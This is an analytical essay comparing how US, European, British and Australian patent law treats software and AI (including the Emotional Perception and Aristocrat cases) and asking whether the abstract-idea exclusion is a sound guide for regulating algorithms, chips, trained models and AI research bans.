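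Now suppose that the company changes only the purpose, using the heart monitor's network and hardware to sort a law firm's documents by subject. The claim still passes the first test because it includes a processor. But the EPO regards classifying texts solely by their content as a linguistic purpose, so it disregards the network at the intermediate step. That leaves only an ordinary computer, which nobody can patent.

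An applicant without a technical purpose has one other route, because EPO course material states that mathematics can also contribute through a specific technical implementation designed with the computer's internal functioning in mind. An algorithm that divides its work to suit the memory of a particular type of chip might qualify.

That route has limits. In *Mitsubishi* (2022), a board of appeal upheld the refusal of an application for a neural network that took less storage because it had fewer connections than usual. The board reasoned that the smaller network would also learn differently, so the company had not shown that it did the same job with fewer resources. The company would have needed to tie the network to a technical task. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, by contrast, the US patent office accepted reduced storage and better retention of old skills as improvements to the model itself,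 without requiring a particular use. Europe readily accepts machine learning as part of something technical, but it is stricter than the US patent office about methods that improve machine learning in general.

### Britain's twenty years with Aerotel

The UK is a member of the European Patent Convention, and section 1 of its Patents Act 1977 follows Article 52. British judges are not strictly bound by the EPO's boards, however, and in 2006 the boards' decisions pointed in several directions. In *Aerotel v Telco*, the Court of Appeal set out its own four-step test:

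1. Interpret the claim.
2. Identify what the inventor has actually contributed to human knowledge.
3. Ask whether that contribution consists solely of excluded matter.
4. Check whether the contribution is technical.

If a claim covers an ordinary computer running a new formula, the contribution at step two is the formula, which is excluded matter, so the claim fails at step three. The court rejected the any-hardware approach because it thought that approach would let a new story printed in a book or a new song on a CD past the exclusion. The EPO answers that such claims fail later, for lack of an inventive step.

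Aerotel's test was simple to explain, and staff at the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) used it for almost twenty years. But Lord Justice Jacob, who wrote the judgment, warned that the UK might have to reconsider if the Enlarged Board ever ruled on the question. The Board did so in *G 1/19*, and the Supreme Court got the chance to respond in a case about a start-up's music recommendation system.

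### How the Emotional Perception system works

Emotional Perception AI wanted to recommend songs, videos or texts that evoke feelings similar to those evoked by one the user already likes. Its method starts with pairs of songs that people have described. A language system converts each description into a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so songs with similar descriptions end up close together.

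A second neural network, the one in the patent application, sees only measurable properties of the music such as tempo, tone and volume. It places each song on another map. During training, the computer compares the two maps and adjusts the network's weights to bring them into line. One simple way to write the total error is:

E(w) = Σ (pᵢⱼ(w) − sᵢⱼ)²

Here sᵢⱼ is the distance between songs i and j on the map of descriptions, and pᵢⱼ(w) is the distance between them on the map of physical properties, as placed by the network with weights w. Suppose listeners describe two songs in nearly the same words, so sᵢⱼ is 0.2, but the untrained network places them 0.9 apart. The pair adds (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49 to the error, and training changes the weights to bring the songs closer.

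After training, the developer freezes the weights. The system can then place a new song on the map from its sound alone, even if nobody has ever described it, and recommend the songs nearest to it.

UKIPO refused the application as a computer program as such. The High Court reversed that decision, holding that a neural network is not a program, but the Court of Appeal reinstated the refusal. On February 11, 2026, five Supreme Court justices unanimously allowed the company's appeal.

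### Why the Supreme Court gave up Aerotel

Briggs and Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, gave most weight to uniformity. Countries that share a treaty should interpret it alike, so British courts follow the Enlarged Board unless they are convinced that its view is wrong or outside the range of reasonable disagreement. Jacob had once compared the UK to a ship in a convoy, which may steer away if the commodore is heading for the rocks, but the justices found no such error in the Board's view.

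The justices also found the EPO's reading closer to the treaty's text, because they thought the *Aerotel* test mixed up questions that the treaty keeps separate. Article 52(2) lists things that are not inventions, but the *Aerotel* test was based on the inventor's contribution. Identifying that contribution requires knowing what existed before, which the treaty covers in separate articles on novelty and inventive step.

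The Comptroller General of Patents, who heads UKIPO, defended the old test on three grounds. First, the company had not identified any case that the new approach would have decided differently, so the change would cause disruption without benefit. Second, the new approach might force British courts to adopt the EPO's whole method of assessing inventive step, and combining that with British practice would create a "Frankenstein monster". Third, the any-hardware test was a formality, because any competent drafter could satisfy it by mentioning a computer.

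The justices replied that UKIPO has to apply the law correctly even if the results stay the same, in which case the change would require only some retraining. They kept the existing British test for inventive step, known as *Pozzoli*, which asks how the invention differs from earlier knowledge and whether a skilled person would have found those differences obvious. They conceded that the any-hardware test is very easy to pass but thought the words "as such" justified it.

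The Comptroller's last argument was the strongest as a description of practice. Since July 14, 2026, UKIPO's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026) has required examiners to object under the exclusion if, and only if, a claim involves no technical means. Few applicants will file such a claim. GJE's *UKIPO practice note applying Emotional Perception* adds that an examiner who finds one feature contributing to technical character at the intermediate step has already shown that the claim passes the first hurdle. The exclusion now matters almost entirely because it affects which features count toward inventive step.

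### A neural network is a program, and not a machine

The company's main argument was that the exclusion for programs did not apply to its system at all. Engineers can build a neural network directly in electronic circuits, with no central processor carrying out commands one after another. The company maintained that a network built this way contains no program, and that one running on an ordinary computer merely imitates it. Two professional bodies that intervened in the case, the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys and the IP Federation, also argued that weights are data the network uses rather than instructions to a computer.

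Briggs and Leggatt rejected both arguments. They first considered what a computer is. The Court of Appeal had defined it as a machine that processes information. That definition would include smoke detectors and old jukeboxes, so the justices required that people use the machine to perform computations. They refused to limit the word to conventional digital computers, because the treaty's drafters must have expected technology to change. Analogue and quantum computers therefore qualify, as do circuits dedicated to running one neural network.

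A program is a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data. A neural network fits this definition because its weights, the number and arrangement of its artificial neurons, and the mathematical function each neuron applies together determine what the machine does with an input.

The justices did not think it mattered that training had produced the weights, since programmers have long used programs to write other programs, or that no human could have predicted their values. They held that a trained network remains a program even when a manufacturer has fixed its weights permanently in a chip. They followed *Gale's Application*, a 1991 British case in which an inventor had stored instructions in a memory chip that nobody could alter.

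The ruling places the trained model, at least in British patent law, on the same side of the line as programs and algorithms, and the chip that runs it on the other side. The justices called the network an "abstract entity" and supported this by observing that an engineer can implement the same network on several kinds of hardware. This shows that a network is different from any particular machine, but not that it is as general as a formula, which a developer can use to train any number of different models.

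The company lost this argument but still won, because its claims mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device. These all involve hardware, so the claims did not relate to a program as such. The justices also remarked that a neural network can run only on hardware. That remark, if taken literally, would let any neural network pass the first test, even one claimed without a machine. The EPO's guidelines are more cautious. The justices did not have to settle the point because the company's claims already included hardware.

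### What happened when the case went back

The Supreme Court did not grant the patent. It sent the application back to UKIPO to carry out the intermediate step and then decide whether the invention was new and inventive. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), nobody had applied the intermediate step in the UK before. The parties had argued the case almost entirely in Aerotel's terms, and the justices did not want to set a binding precedent without first hearing from specialist judges and UKIPO.

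They did advise examiners to identify the technical character of the invention as a whole, then ask whether each feature contributes to that character. It does not matter whether the feature would be technical on its own.

UKIPO is still refusing the company's application, now on a different ground, much as the Comptroller predicted. It issued a first new examination report on March 27, 2026, according to the patent attorneys D Young & Co. A further report on May 28 concluded that the claims lack an inventive step, according to GJE's *Emotional Perception the story continues*. By October 2 a hearing officer had refused the application, according to World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* (2026). The company's lawyer complained of "archaic thinking", while the hearing officer insisted that his reasoning followed the Supreme Court's.

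FLIR, which makes marine sensors, had more success with its patent application for a ship's display that shows only the relevant part of a dial. If the wind angle is 50 degrees, the screen might show the section from 0 to 60 instead of the full circle, which makes the reading larger. When the wind shifts past 60, the display moves to the next section after a short delay, which prevents flickering when the wind wavers between 59 and 61.

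Lewis Silkin's *Charting a New Course for Computer-Implemented Inventions* (2026) describes how the new test was applied to this application. The examiner had excluded nearly all of the dial's features as presentation of information, but the hearing officer restored most of them because the display responded to real sensor data. The officer also counted the delay, because a steady display distracts the crew less, and relied on an EPO decision about a system that hides advertisements from drivers near junctions. The officer excluded only three features, including an attractive sliding animation, and the examiner must now reconsider inventive step.

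The FLIR case is evidence of how much discretion the new test leaves. The examiner and the hearing officer applied the same three steps to the same claim and disagreed about most of its features. Lewis Silkin takes the case as evidence that the new test can produce materially different results from Aerotel. It is weaker evidence of that, because whether FLIR will get its patent is still undecided and nobody can know what a hearing officer would have done with the claim under Aerotel.

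### Australia's artificial state of affairs

Australia's Patents Act requires an invention to be a "manner of manufacture", a phrase that goes back to an English statute of the 1620s. The Act has no list like Article 52(2), but courts have traditionally excluded mere schemes, abstract ideas and theories because they have no practical effect, as Wilkinson and Lee explain in *Aristocrat's gamble with patenting electronic gaming machines finally pays off*.

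Australia's highest court, the High Court, gave the phrase its modern meaning in the *NRDC* case of 1959. The National Research Development Corporation had discovered that certain known chemicals kill weeds without harming particular crops. The patent office objected that the method manufactured nothing. The court held that a process is eligible if it brings about an "artificially created state of affairs" of economic value, and that a field without weeds qualified.

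A computer changes state whenever it does anything, so every program would pass a literal reading of the test. The Full Court of the Federal Court, which hears patent appeals below the High Court, rejected that reading in *Research Affiliates* (2014). The case concerned a share index that weighted companies by measures such as sales instead of stock market value. A computer calculated the index, but the court regarded the invention as only a financial scheme that produced information.

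*RPL Central* followed in 2015 and concerned software that helped people get credit for skills they had learned at work. The software fetched the official criteria for a qualification, turned them into questions and collected the answers. The Full Court accepted that the system was useful and needed a computer, but found that the computer was doing what computers ordinarily do and that any ingenuity lay in the scheme.

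### One slot machine and thirteen judges

Aristocrat, a slot machine manufacturer, tested this approach with a new game. Baxter, in *Australia*, describes machines with a special "feature game" that awards prizes according to "configurable symbols" on the screen. The case was difficult because the novelty lay in the rules of the game. Nobody disputed that a slot machine is a physical object, but its electronics were conventional.

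A Federal Court judge ruled for Aristocrat in 2020. The Full Court reversed that decision in 2021, and its majority devised a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the claimed invention is implemented by a computer and, if so, whether it is an advance in computer technology. Aristocrat's game failed the second step because it was an advance in gaming.

This test is narrower than the EPO's. The heart monitor might have passed in Europe because detecting irregular heartbeats is a technical purpose, but it is hard to call that an advance in computers. An Australian judge could have avoided rejecting the monitor only by deciding at the first step that it was really a medical device, and the test gave little guidance on how to decide that.

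In 2022 six High Court judges heard the case and split three to three. Both groups disliked the two-step test, but they disagreed about what Aristocrat had invented. Three judges thought it was a new game on an ordinary machine, while Justices Gordon, Edelman and Steward thought it was a slot machine whose screen, controls and game rules worked together as one device. As in *Alice*, the outcome depended largely on how generally the judges described the claim.

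Under Australian law, a tie leaves the lower court's order standing. POF's *Advance in Computer Technology Not Required* explains that the split affirmed the Full Court's orders but not its reasons, so the High Court set no binding precedent. When Aristocrat's remaining claims went back to the original judge, he considered himself bound by the Full Court's 2021 reasoning and ruled against the company. Aristocrat appealed again.

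On September 16, 2025, a differently composed Full Court adopted the approach of Gordon, Edelman and Steward and found all the remaining claims eligible. By then, according to Mallesons' *Back to the future*, 13 judges had taken part in five decisions. Under the new test, an abstract idea is eligible only if implementing it on a computer produces an artificial state of affairs and a useful result. Merely manipulating the idea on a computer is not enough, but the inventor no longer has to improve computers.

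On February 5, 2026, the High Court refused the Patents Commissioner special leave to appeal. Mondaq's *High Court favours software patents* quotes the court's short explanation that the Full Court had applied "established principles". Such refusals do not create binding precedent, so another Full Court could in theory depart from the 2025 decision if it found a compelling reason or thought the decision clearly wrong.

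The new test is easier for applicants to pass, but its central distinction is unclear. A share index is useful to investors, and a computer that calculates one ends up in a different state, so the claim in *Research Affiliates* could almost pass. It probably still fails because its only output is information, while a slot machine takes bets and awards prizes. Emotional Perception's system would fall between them. It sends a song to a listener's phone, which looks like a useful result, but a judge could also describe the song as a recommendation, and therefore as information.

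Australia's patent office, IP Australia, has moved cautiously. After the September ruling it promised opportunities for feedback and issued an official notice in October, as recorded in its *Aristocrat Technologies Australia Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Patents* (2025). In the meantime it told applicants with questions to contact its supervising examiners. After the High Court refused leave, IP Australia said it was consulting interested groups and would update its practice and examination manual to follow the 2025 decision. Applicants will learn what "merely manipulated" means in practice when examiners apply the revised manual to ordinary business software.

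### Where each system filters

Different patent systems may refuse the same claim at different stages. A judge can often assess eligibility from the wording of the patent, before anyone has gathered evidence. Assessing inventive step requires a search for earlier inventions and a view of what a specialist would have found obvious. The European approach therefore takes more work for each claim, but the examiner does not have to decide at the outset what the whole invention really is. Disagreement can still arise over individual features, as it did over FLIR's dial.

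| System | Does naming an ordinary computer make a claim eligible? | Where most of the filtering happens |
|---|---|---|
| US courts | No | At eligibility, where judges look for something significantly more than the abstract idea |
| European Patent Office | Yes | After eligibility, when examiners disregard features that make no technical contribution and test the rest for inventive step |
| UK, 2006 to February 2026 | No | At eligibility, where examiners asked whether the inventor's contribution was solely excluded matter |
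| UK since February 2026 | Yes | After eligibility, as at the European Patent Office, but with the British test for inventive step |
| Australia since September 2025 | No | At eligibility, where judges ask whether the computer merely manipulates an idea or produces a useful result |

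## Sorting the parts of an AI system, and testing the analogy

Suppose a music-streaming company designs a chip for running neural networks, develops a method for training them, trains one, and uses it to recommend songs to subscribers. Its lawyers file separate patent claims for the chip, the training method, the file of weights and the recommendation service. An AI statute that copied patent law's abstract-idea exclusion would exempt from regulation whatever patent offices reject as abstract, so how they rule on these claims is a first test of the analogy.

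Some of the answers are settled, because a patent office or a court has dealt with a very similar claim. The others are inferences, including every Australian answer, since the leading ruling there concerned a slot machine.

### Four claims in three patent systems

The chip is the part most likely to be eligible for a patent. The USPTO's *2024 Guidance Update on Patent Subject Matter Eligibility, Including on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a hypothetical application to train examiners. One of its claims covers an integrated circuit for neural networks. The circuit has an array of hardware "neurons", each with a register, a microprocessor and at least one input, and further circuits that connect the neurons and store the weights. The claim is eligible because it does not set out an abstract idea, although it involves mathematics, as almost every invention does at some level. European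 examiners would presumably count the circuits as technical features, and an Australian judge would see a new physical device. The company must still show that its circuit is new and inventive.

This applies only if the company has invented a circuit. If it claims an ordinary chip programmed with its training method, a US judge will probably treat that as a claim to the method itself, as the Supreme Court did with Alice Corporation's claims to computer systems.

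Whether a training method is eligible for a patent depends on whether it is a standard textbook method. The USPTO's hypothetical application also includes a claim to training a network with gradient descent and backpropagation (the usual procedure for calculating the gradient), then using the network to find and analyse anomalies in data. The USPTO classes the training as mathematical calculation, and finding and analysing the anomalies as steps a person could do mentally. The computer and the network add only an instruction to apply these ideas, so the claim is ineligible. The Federal Circuit took the same view of generic training in *Recentive*.

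If the company has improved the training itself, as Google did in *Ex parte Desjardins*, US examiners must treat the method as eligible. Bloomberg Government describes them as now assessing eligibility "through the lens of technical contribution", which sounds like the European approach. But the EPO would count the improvement only if it served a technical purpose or was adapted to how particular hardware works, and recommending songs is probably not a technical purpose. An Australian judge might object that training merely turns numbers into other numbers, but a method that made computers work better would be harder to dismiss.

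The weights file is the hardest part to classify. A list of numbers is not a process or a machine, and it would be hard to call it a manufacture. The lawyers could claim a memory device that stores the list, but an ordinary memory device adds as little as the ordinary computer did in *Alice*. The nearest US authority is again *Desjardins*. Kim notes that Google's claims included "data structure elements" about adjusting some values while preserving others. However, Google claimed a way of training rather than the resulting file.

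The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) treats a neural network as a program, so a British claim would pass the first test only because it includes the memory device. The company would then have to show that the weights contribute something technical. An Australian judge would probably treat the weights as information.

A patent on one exact list of numbers would be worth little in any case. A competitor could run a few more training steps, which would change most of the numbers slightly, and the new file would no longer match the claim.

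The recommendation service closely resembles the one that Emotional Perception tried to patent. The UK Supreme Court found that application eligible, but left the patent office to decide whether the invention was new and inventive. In the US, the service would probably be ineligible. The law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises *Recentive* as excluding claims that merely apply "established methods of machine learning" to "new data environments", and a catalogue of songs is such an environment.

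The USPTO's example shows how a similar claim could succeed. Its third claim uses the same generic training, but the network monitors internet traffic. When it detects a malicious packet of data, the system traces the sender, drops the packet and blocks further traffic from that address, all in real time. The USPTO treats the claim as eligible because those last steps improve network security.

| Claim | United States | EPO and UK | Australia |
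|---|---|---|---|
| New chip design | Eligible (settled at the patent office) | Eligible, and the circuits count toward inventive step (inference) | Eligible (inference) |
| Textbook training method on an ordinary computer | Ineligible (settled) | Eligible, but fails on inventive step (settled in EPO practice) | Probably ineligible (inference) |
| Improved training method | Eligible at the patent office (settled), open in court | Eligible, but counts toward inventive step only with a technical purpose or a hardware-specific design (settled in EPO practice) | Possibly eligible (inference) |
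| Weights on an ordinary memory device | Probably ineligible (inference) | Eligible, but probably fails later (inference) | Probably ineligible (inference) |
| Song recommendation service | Probably ineligible (inference) | Eligible (settled in the UK), but the UK Supreme Court did not decide inventive step | Uncertain |

The American results would make a strange list of things to regulate. A legislator who followed them could restrict the tool that blocks hackers and Google's method for reducing forgetting, but would have to leave alone a textbook training method, however large the model it produced. The weights would probably be exempt too, although someone who steals them gets most of what the developer paid for. These results make sense for patents, which depend on what an inventor has added, but a dangerous model may have nothing new about it except its size.

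### The preemption rationale and its critic

The table might only show that patent officials misapply a good principle. That principle, preemption, has been the Supreme Court's main justification for the exclusion since *Benson*. On this view, abstract ideas are the basic tools of science, so a patent on one would hold up a lot of later work. In *Mayo*, the justices wrote that monopolising such tools "might tend to impede innovation more than it would tend to promote it".

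In *Against the Abstract-Ideas Exclusion*, Shahshahani (2025) accepts that abstract ideas tend to have more later uses than applied ones. But an idea with many uses is also more valuable, so society has more reason to reward whoever finds it. The Court considers the extra harm from patenting a basic idea but overlooks the extra benefit.

For the Court to be right, costs must overtake benefits as ideas become more abstract. Let a stand for how abstract an invention is, b(a) for the social benefit of allowing a patent on it and c(a) for the social cost. There must then be some level a* at which the balance changes:

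b(a) > c(a) when a < a*, and b(a) < c(a) when a > a*

Shahshahani calls this the single-crossing condition, because the two curves cross once. Suppose a patent on a narrow invention encourages research worth $10 million and costs later users $6 million. If a basic idea has ten times as many uses, and both figures grow tenfold, a patent on it brings $100 million and costs $60 million, so society gains $40 million instead of $4 million. The exclusion makes sense only if the cost grows faster than the benefit, say to $120 million, and Shahshahani finds no reason in the Court's opinions to expect that.

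In Shahshahani's view, copyright is different. Nobody can own the idea of a love story between children of hostile families, but this does little harm to literature, because the value of *Romeo and Juliet* lies in how Shakespeare wrote it. In science, the abstract statement may be the main achievement, as with the fundamental theorem of calculus, which was harder to find than many of its later uses.

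A defender of the Court could point to the cost of bargaining. The owner of a narrow invention can find the few firms that need it and sell them licences, but the owner of a basic formula would have to deal with thousands of users in unrelated fields, some of whom would not know they needed permission. Many small projects would never start, because negotiating a licence would cost more than they could earn. If so, costs could well rise faster than benefits.

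The evidence on this is mixed. Shahshahani cites a 2015 study by Galasso and Schankerman, which found that other inventors cited a patent substantially more often after a court struck it down, although the effect varied widely between fields. Sampat and Williams found in 2019 that patents on human genes had little or no effect on later publications, clinical trials or diagnostic tests. Neither result concerns mathematics, so they neither prove nor refute the single-crossing condition for algorithms. Shahshahani argues only that the law has no good reason to treat abstract ideas differently from applied ones, not that abstract ideas should be patentable.

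According to *Progress Preempted* (Capron, Rajan and colleagues, 2025), US judges have stopped using preemption to decide cases. In *Ariosa* (2015), a patent owner showed that others could still use fetal DNA in ways outside its claims, but lost. The Federal Circuit ruled in 2017 that an owner cannot save an otherwise ineligible claim by showing that it leaves some uses free. In *American Axle* (2020), the same court held that a method of making car drive shafts was directed to Hooke's law, the basic physics of springs, although the patent left many other uses of that law open.

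Capron and colleagues, who are patent lawyers, want judges to return to preemption. Shahshahani calls the gap between the test and its rationale a blessing, because the test lets courts throw out obvious patents early and the rationale was faulty anyway. They agree that the gap exists, so a legislator who hopes to borrow both the line the test draws and the rationale for it would have to choose one.

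### From a private right to a public duty

A patent is a private right, so its owner can sue infringers, charge them for permission or ignore them. A regulation imposes a public duty that the state enforces. No private owner can sell exemptions from it, and it usually lasts until someone repeals it. It can also require people to act, for example by testing a product or reporting an accident, whereas a patent only lets its owner stop people from doing things.

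Shahshahani finds four justifications for the exclusion in the case law. Besides preemption, judges have objected that patents on abstract ideas would be too broad, that they would cover uses nobody has foreseen, and that such ideas existed before anyone discovered them. These justifications differ in how well they apply when the aim is to prevent harm.

Shahshahani's objection about incentives does not apply to regulation, because a regulation does not reward the person who discovered the idea. This helps the case for leaving algorithms unregulated, since regulation would still burden later users without providing that offsetting benefit. But regulation can also prevent harm, and a legislator has to weigh that benefit against the burden.

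With AI regulation, there is a reason to expect the costs of a broader target to overtake the benefits. Suppose that 10,000 organisations train models by gradient descent and five of them could build something dangerous. If a licence costs each applicant $50,000, licensing only those five would cost $250,000 in total, while licensing everyone who uses the method would cost $500 million. The broader rule would add 9,995 organisations, none of which could build something dangerous. Breadth is therefore a better argument against regulating algorithms than against patenting them.

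This argument is still not decisive, because the legislator may be unable to tell in advance which five organisations are dangerous, and a disaster could cost far more than $500 million. The burden can also be lighter. A form that takes $100 of staff time would cost the 10,000 users $1 million in total. A patent on gradient descent would let its owner forbid the method outright, whereas a regulator can impose a much milder duty. A drafter therefore has to consider how heavy a duty is as well as how many people it binds.

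The worry about unforeseen uses also applies to AI regulation. A rule on a training method will apply to inventions that nobody imagined when the rule passed. Legislators sometimes want that breadth, because they cannot foresee every danger.

Judges sometimes confuse breadth with vagueness, and Shahshahani uses an old case about light bulbs to distinguish them. A claim to a filament made of "carbonized fibrous or textile material" is broader than one to carbonised paper, but no more abstract. Mathematics is unusually precise. A statute that banned the formula for updating weights would be clear, and it would stop most machine learning.

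Existing AI statutes, by contrast, tend to define AI too broadly. The Good Science Project's *Regulating “AI” Is Confusing* (2024) points out that the US federal definition includes any machine-based system that makes recommendations affecting its environment, which would cover Microsoft Word's autocorrect from two decades ago.

The argument that ideas existed before their discovery is not a reason against regulating them. In *Flook*, the justices noted that gravity worked before Newton described it, so a patent would take from the public something it already had. That is a reason against private ownership, but governments still require licences to handle uranium, which existed before physicists understood it.

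A patent on an idea would not stop others from thinking about it, though people also worry that it would. As Shahshahani explains, the Patent Act defines infringement as making, using, offering, selling or importing an invention without permission, which covers neither thinking nor research as such. If Newton had patented his law of gravity, a juggler would not infringe it, but a toy maker who used the formula to choose the weights of revolving balls would. Researchers still have little protection in practice, because experiments often require using the invention, and in 2002 the Federal Circuit narrowed the exception for experiments to almost nothing.

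An AI statute has no such list. Legislators can regulate only building or selling a system, or they can also regulate publishing and teaching. Constitutional protection for speech might stop them, but that is a separate body of law. If they want researchers to remain free to think and publish, they have to write that into the statute, because the abstract-idea exclusion will not protect that freedom.

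### Hardware is the wrong lesson

Patent applicants usually succeed by moving from a general idea to a specific application. AI chips do not fit that pattern because they are about as general in their uses as the algorithms they run. The processors that train a chatbot can also be used to forecast the weather or search for new drugs. An argument against regulating algorithms because they are general therefore applies to chips too.

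Anyone can use gradient descent, but only a small number of companies own tens of thousands of advanced chips. A rule limited to purchases of that size would therefore bind far fewer people than a rule on gradient descent, even though it would affect many kinds of work. This difference comes from the chip market and has nothing to do with whether a chip is abstract.

The closest thing in regulation to an "application" in the patent sense is a use, such as diagnosing patients or blocking network attacks. A legislator who followed patent law faithfully would write rules for particular uses and would have no special interest in hardware. The case law supports this reading, because no patent system bases its decision only on whether a machine is present. Adding an ordinary computer did not make Alice Corporation's claims eligible for a patent. In Britain, any hardware is enough to clear what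 the UK Supreme Court calls a "very low hurdle", but the examiner then considers other features.

The law regulates dangerous germs whether or not they can be patented, so the analogy is also wrong to assume that anything ineligible for a patent is exempt from regulation. *Reinventing the “Inventive Concept”* (Chu, 2024) recounts the 1980 case *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a patent on genetically engineered bacteria because they were the inventor's handiwork and not nature's. Naturally occurring bacteria would have been ineligible.

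Federal law applies the same prohibition to natural and laboratory-made pathogens because both can kill people. The Good Science Project reproduces part of a list of agents and toxins that people may not possess or transport, with narrow exceptions for research. The list includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses, which are products of nature and so could not be patented in their natural form. It also includes laboratory-made hybrids of SARS viruses, which might be eligible for a patent under *Chakrabarty*.

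Finance offers an example closer to software. The Supreme Court called intermediated settlement an abstract idea, but governments closely supervise the clearing houses that do it every day. Conversely, a company with a patent on a new drug still needs regulators' approval to sell it, because a patent lets its owner exclude others but doesn't give permission to use the invention.

### "Just math"

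The popular form of the analogy is Marc Andreessen's slogan that restricting AI means restricting "math, software, and chips". Hays reports that Andreessen had already written in 2023 that regulating AI, which he equated with mathematics, was "the foundation of a new totalitarianism". Dario Amodei replied at a San Francisco conference in November 2024 that the brain is "just math" too, and that by Andreessen's logic nobody should have feared Hitler.

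Both men had a stake in the matter. Andreessen's firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies. Amodei runs an AI company that had backed a California bill to regulate the industry, but the governor vetoed it.

Andreessen is right that a rule on AI restricts what some people may do with mathematics, software or chips. A law against counterfeiting likewise restricts what people may do with paper and ink, and few would call that a reason to repeal it. His point counts against a rule only if the rule would restrict too many harmless activities. That may be true of a licence for everyone who uses gradient descent, but it is much less plausible for a testing requirement on a few very large models. His mention of chips also weakens the appeal to mathematics, since chips are manufactured goods.

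Amodei's reply refutes the claim that mathematics is harmless or beyond the reach of law, but someone could accept everything he said about brains and still oppose rules on algorithms.

The Good Science Project had answered this objection a month earlier, in a more careful version of Andreessen's argument. It agreed that both brains and AI systems can do great harm, and concluded that governments should regulate them the same way. Governments punish fraud itself, whether the criminal used words, spreadsheets or a neural network, rather than setting up a "National Synapse Committee" to prevent it. Nobody knows how to write a useful rule about linear algebra or the chips that perform it.

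This is a good argument against rules on formulas, but a weaker one against rules on trained models. Unlike a brain, a model is something a company makes on purpose, can test before release and can copy a million times. Governments regulate manufactured products before they hurt anyone, and the Good Science Project itself approves of the US Food and Drug Administration checking AI tools used in medicine.

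The group's best example also supports a broader conclusion than the group intends. The group praises the list of pathogens as a rule "targeted at the right level", but that rule forbids even possessing smallpox, because the material is so dangerous that punishment after a release would come too late. If a weights file ever posed a comparable danger, the same reasoning would support controls on who may hold it. In 2024 the group thought it "almost inconceivable" that a language model would make any difference to a bioterrorist. That is a prediction about what models can do, and calling them mathematics does not make it more or less likely to be true.

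### The practical case for hardware

Someone who favours hardware rules can concede all of this and still be right. The best argument for such rules is that officials can count large shipments of chips and the few companies that make them, while an algorithm can spread without anyone noticing. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of abstract ideas, and it would work equally well if mathematics were patentable.

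Patent owners have a similar problem with hidden algorithms. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg asks how the owner of a patent on training a model could detect infringement, even if the patent is valid. A competitor trains its models on its own servers, and the finished product may not reveal which method it used. A regulator is better placed than a patent owner, because legislators can give it powers to inspect premises and demand records before any lawsuit. The regulator still has to know whose premises to inspect, and chip sales records could help.

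The practical argument for regulating hardware depends on facts that can change. If dangerous models came to need only hardware that thousands of ordinary firms own, a rule on chips would bind nearly as many harmless users as a rule on training methods. Drafters who regulate hardware therefore have to check from time to time how many chips a dangerous model requires and who owns that many.

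## Rules on algorithms and research

A rule on chips works only while dangerous models need many chips, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, therefore want governments to restrict algorithm research as well as hardware. They hope to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction.

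### What a rule could forbid

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual arithmetic. A law on algorithms could apply to her at several points:

- A ban on discovery would stop her from running the experiments, before she knew whether the method worked.
- A ban on publication would let her finish the work but not post the paper or the code.
- A ban on sharing would also cover private emails, lectures and what she tells a new employer.
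- A ban on use would let everyone read about the method, but no developer could train a model with it.

A patent restricts use and requires publication, but applying for one can also lead to secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can order an applicant to keep an invention secret for national security reasons, and can forbid the inventor to use it. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An order depends on the danger of disclosure, not on whether the invention is eligible for a patent, so the patent system can stop an inventor from publishing a formula even though nobody can own it.

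Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite the Act as a precedent for their draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of general-purpose AI. Member countries would have to limit chips and training runs. They would also have to prevent research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on ways to train models outside monitored buildings. The ban would extend to funding, supervising, teaching and publishing such work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, so the treaty would restrict the use of methods as well as research on them.

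### Why chip limits might not last

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it anyway because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute, so progress continues if governments limit only compute.

Some of this progress is gradual. Developers need less arithmetic each year to reach a given capability, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Monitoring home computers may be impossible, and Scher and colleagues consider it morally undesirable. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the arithmetic required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also develop a kind of AI unlike today's neural networks that needs far less computing from the start.

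This argument doesn't depend on MIRI's views about extinction. Anyone who relies on chip limits to control a danger, such as AI help with biological weapons, has the same problem. Governments could respond to gradual algorithmic progress by lowering the limits every year, at least for a while, but that wouldn't work against a sudden jump.

MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, admit that a research ban would not stop all research. *Why a research ban?*, from the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, and that some might even form an underground network to share results. But they expect that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

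They offer no data for that figure, and a colleague is much less optimistic. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects a ban to cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. In a field of 10,000 researchers, 0.1 percent would be ten people, while 1 to 10 percent of the effort would equal the work of 100 to 1,000. For comparison, OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5. Ten scattered enthusiasts might achieve little, but a government that secretly hired several hundred experts could make real progress.

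### Secret from birth

The main legal model for such a ban is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but the Act made a whole category of nuclear information, called "restricted data", secret by law. The category now covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy.

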